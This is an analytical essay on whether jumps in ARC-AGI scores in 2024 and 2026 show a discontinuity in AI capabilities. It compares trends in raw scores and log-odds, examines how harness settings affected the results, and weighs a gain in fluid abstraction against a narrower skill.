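François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure fluid abstraction, so their scores can help check the claim that a gain in this ability would cause a sudden jump in AI's general capabilities. Scores rose suddenly twice, on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 and on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026.

### o3 and the first two tests

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, then scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet, who called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase". ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the hidden test set had 100 tasks, so luck can't explain a rise of 70 points.

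AI Impacts' straight-line formula puts o3 more than half a century ahead of trend. Scores had been rising by 1.25 points a year, so another 70.7 points amount to 56.6 years of progress, and only about seven months had passed. Most of that lead comes from the scale, because a score near 0% hardly moves even while ability is growing. One correction is to replace the score with its log-odds,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

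where *p* is the score as a fraction. If scores follow the usual S-shaped curve, log-odds rise evenly with ability.

But the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so the answer depends on how often GPT-3 would have succeeded on a much longer test. o3 was about 3.5 years ahead of trend if GPT-3's true success rate was 0.1%, and about 6.4 years ahead if it was 0.5%. These figures are probably too high, because Chollet's comparison skips the o1 models released between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public examples.

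Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize released in March 2025, climbed in smaller steps. By November, the best entry in ARC Prize's contest had reached 24% at $0.20 per task, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports. ARC Prize (2025) listed scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq that has a model repeatedly revise its answers. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

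### ARC-AGI-3 from March to December 2026

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently a model completes levels, not just on how many games it wins. For each level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of moves with the median for people who finished that level. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more moves than the median. People scored this way would also lose credit for extra moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

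The table gives scores on the hidden games. The standard harness is the same minimal setup for every company's models, while the provider adapter uses a company's own tools for managing a model's memory.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | — |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | — |
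| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | — |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | — | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The launch score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and most of the later adapter scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores for October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

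Astra's lead was brief. Fable 5.2 beat it on the standard harness within ten weeks, and Google's Argon, with adapters, came within three points of it in less than six weeks. Smaller models stayed far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

On December 4, ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest, in which the winning programs are open source and run offline. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the level ARC Prize had set for its grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, which EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the grand prize for that test is still unclaimed.

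### How much of the rise came from the harness

In July, OpenAI investigated why Sol did badly at simple games even though it had already solved open problems in mathematics. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

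OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Whether such changes are fair depends on what the test is for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

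OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists its 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% and notes the change of harness in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both from the standard harness. Another fair comparison would use the extra settings for both models. On the public games, these settings multiplied Sol's odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by about four. The same factor would raise Sol's score on the hidden games from 7.8% to about 25%, against Astra's 99.9%, so Astra is far ahead in either comparison.

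The July and September harnesses may not have been identical. ARC Prize describes the standard harness as a minimal interface that lets a model carry notes forward. That fits OpenAI's account of the harness used to test Sol, but the code could still have differed. ARC Prize also changed its instructions to the models before the July tests, according to posts copied in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (szatkus, 2026). That change casts more doubt on the pace from March to July than on the rise from July to September.

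Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with no reasoning, compared with 62.7% at the highest effort on the standard harness. On games it solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) with the adapter.

### Two years ahead of trend, or two months

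Based on the table, Astra was about two years ahead of trend. Sol's score came roughly three and a half months after the launch, and Astra's about 1.8 months after Sol's. From launch to Sol, the best score rose by 7.27 points, or about 2.1 a month. At that pace, the 54.9-point rise from Sol to Astra would have taken 26.4 months, about 24.6 months longer than it did.

In log-odds, the record score rose from −5.27 at launch to −2.47 with Sol, a gain of 0.80 a month. Astra raised it to 0.52, a further gain of 2.99, which would have taken 3.7 months at the earlier pace. Astra was therefore only about two months ahead of that pace.

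But Opus 5, not Sol, held the record when Astra came out, and the trend from the launch to Opus 5 is much steeper.

| Trend runs from the launch to | Astra's lead on raw scores | Astra's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 2 years | about 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 3 months | none |

The second trend may hide a jump because it treats Opus 5 as normal progress. AI Impacts' method avoids this by keeping the old trend after a single unusually fast record. On raw scores, that splits the two years into about 10 months for Opus 5 and 14 months for Astra. The summer would then contain two jumps of about a year each, from different companies and less than six weeks apart.

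Sol was also a surprise on raw scores, about 13 months ahead of a straight line through the launch score and Opus 4.8's 1.5%. A straight line that is off by about a year three times in three months describes the trend poorly, so the log-odds figures deserve more weight.

Log-odds can also mislead, because they turn small differences in score near 0% and 100% into large ones. If the launch score had been 0.25% instead of 0.51%, Astra's lead over the trend through Sol would shrink from 1.9 months to 1.2. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at the "high" setting. In log-odds, that gap is nearly as large as the rise from Sol to Astra on the standard harness, so leads calculated from adapter scores mean very little.

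Scores since September show no sign of a lasting acceleration. Extending the log-odds trend from the launch through Opus 5 gives a score of about 96% on the standard harness by November 9, but the best model on that harness, Fable 5.2, scored 81.2%.

### The same model on other measures

Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. That was almost exactly on trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and growth at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured would have raised the record to about 166 by early September.

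The Intelligence Index is harder to interpret because its scale changed. As a result, OpenAI's launch table and the September 9 article by Artificial Analysis (2026) give different figures for Astra's gain over Sol. Astra scored 61.2 in OpenAI's table and 53 in the article, and Artificial Analysis later listed it at 57, so scores can be compared only within one version of the index. Astra was 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table and level with it in the article, so it did not set a clear record in either.

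OpenAI's launch table also allows a comparison on individual tests. The last two columns of the table below show Astra's gain in log-odds, first over Sol and then over the best earlier model with a listed score. The ARC-AGI-3 row uses the standard harness.

| Test | Sol | Best earlier | Astra | Gain over Sol | Gain over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
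| Exploiting software flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 39.0% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 87.8% | 97.6% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 52.6% | 64.6% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 31.4% | 41.4% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
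| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.3% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Astra also did much better than Sol on tests other than ARC-AGI-3. But much of the progress on science and business tasks had already appeared in Fable 5.1, and scores for programming and biology hardly moved. The most striking result is on recent software flaws, although the table lists no rival's score on that test. The flaws were at most a few months old, so Astra had little chance to learn about them in training.

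The cost figures show an improvement of ordinary size. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, but Astra uses fewer tokens, so an Intelligence Index task at maximum effort costs about 60% more than with Sol. A task costs $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1.

Astra did better than Sol on one test of simulated office work and worse on another. Artificial Analysis rates models on an Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model wins a direct comparison. Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test built from projects that last several weeks. By the usual formula, it would win about 63% of comparisons. On the firm's version of GDPval, a set of shorter professional tasks, Astra scored about 45 points lower and would win about 44%. It may have stopped too early on these tasks, since it took 24 turns per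 task compared with Sol's 45.

Astra did not finish any job to an employee's standard when Epoch AI tested it on Epoch's own work, and it is too new to have visibly affected world output.

### What Astra did differently

When Astra played the games, it turned what it saw into compact notes that resembled algebra. For a game with arms that stretch and rotate, it recorded each arm's length, the position of the button that controlled it, and the order in which to extend and retract the arms. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise or as dense.

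Astra also needed little practice. With the adapter, it took fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze with guards, the model wrote a program to find a path, then added the rules of combat, and then modeled how the patrols moved. It also checked its predictions against what happened. People in the trials had no such tools, so this test can't show whether Astra learns faster than they do.

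Weaker versions of this behavior had appeared over the summer. In June, ARC Prize noted that Opus 4.7 had treated a game as a picture, while Opus 4.8 treated it as a system of objects but still pursued the wrong goals. In July, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. This sequence fits Paul Christiano's view that weak versions usually come first.

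Software can also make older models work this way. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan the next ones. With Schema, a combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99% on the public games, and Sol scored 95%. Strands Agents, a maker of software for AI agents, reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with a general-purpose harness. So the older models could do most of the individual steps, and part of Astra's advance was organizing them without outside help.

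But high scores on public games may not carry over to new ones. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6, using an early harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Better abstraction or a narrower skill

These results may mean that AI's fluid abstraction improved sharply in 2026 without causing a general jump in capabilities. Or ARC-AGI-3 may measure something narrower that AI became good at, such as keeping track of a small world with fixed rules.

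Several points support the narrower reading. The games have fixed rules and definite endings. The settings that tripled Sol's score improved its memory but not its ability to form concepts. The contests also show that programs can do well on ARC tests without being generally capable. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Opus 4.5, a much larger and more versatile model, had scored 37.6% on that benchmark a year earlier.

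Training may also have prepared models for this style of test. *ARC Prize 2025* linked the scores of reasoning models to how much relevant knowledge they had absorbed, and described this as a new form of contamination. A model can benefit from practice on thousands of similar games even if it has never seen the hidden ones. A high score would then reflect both experience with this type of puzzle and the ability Chollet wanted to isolate, which is learning from a few examples.

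But memory can't explain the whole rise, because the standard harness limited Astra's memory too, and Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol. Practice on similar games is a weaker explanation for the gains on recent software flaws or for Astra's success at Earthborne Rangers, which has a completely different format. ARC Prize also thinks the mathematical proofs of 2026 drew on the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore.

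The first reading therefore fits better, but only for situations where a model can test its ideas quickly and get a clear answer. Abstraction in those situations improved a great deal within a few months without raising the ECI above trend or making Astra reliable at office work. The ARC games don't test abstraction where feedback is slow or unclear, so the effect of improving it there remains an open question.

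Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, took a similar position in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the model's release. He called the model impressive and felt vindicated, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability was, and suspected that it would work best where a computer can check the answer and run into trouble on open-ended tasks. Artificial Analysis's office-work tests and Epoch's trial are consistent with his suspicion, though neither isolates the use of symbolic models.

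ARC Prize was more enthusiastic, but its co-founder Mike Knoop also wrote that the evidence for calling Astra artificial general intelligence was still lacking. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a solver to invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.
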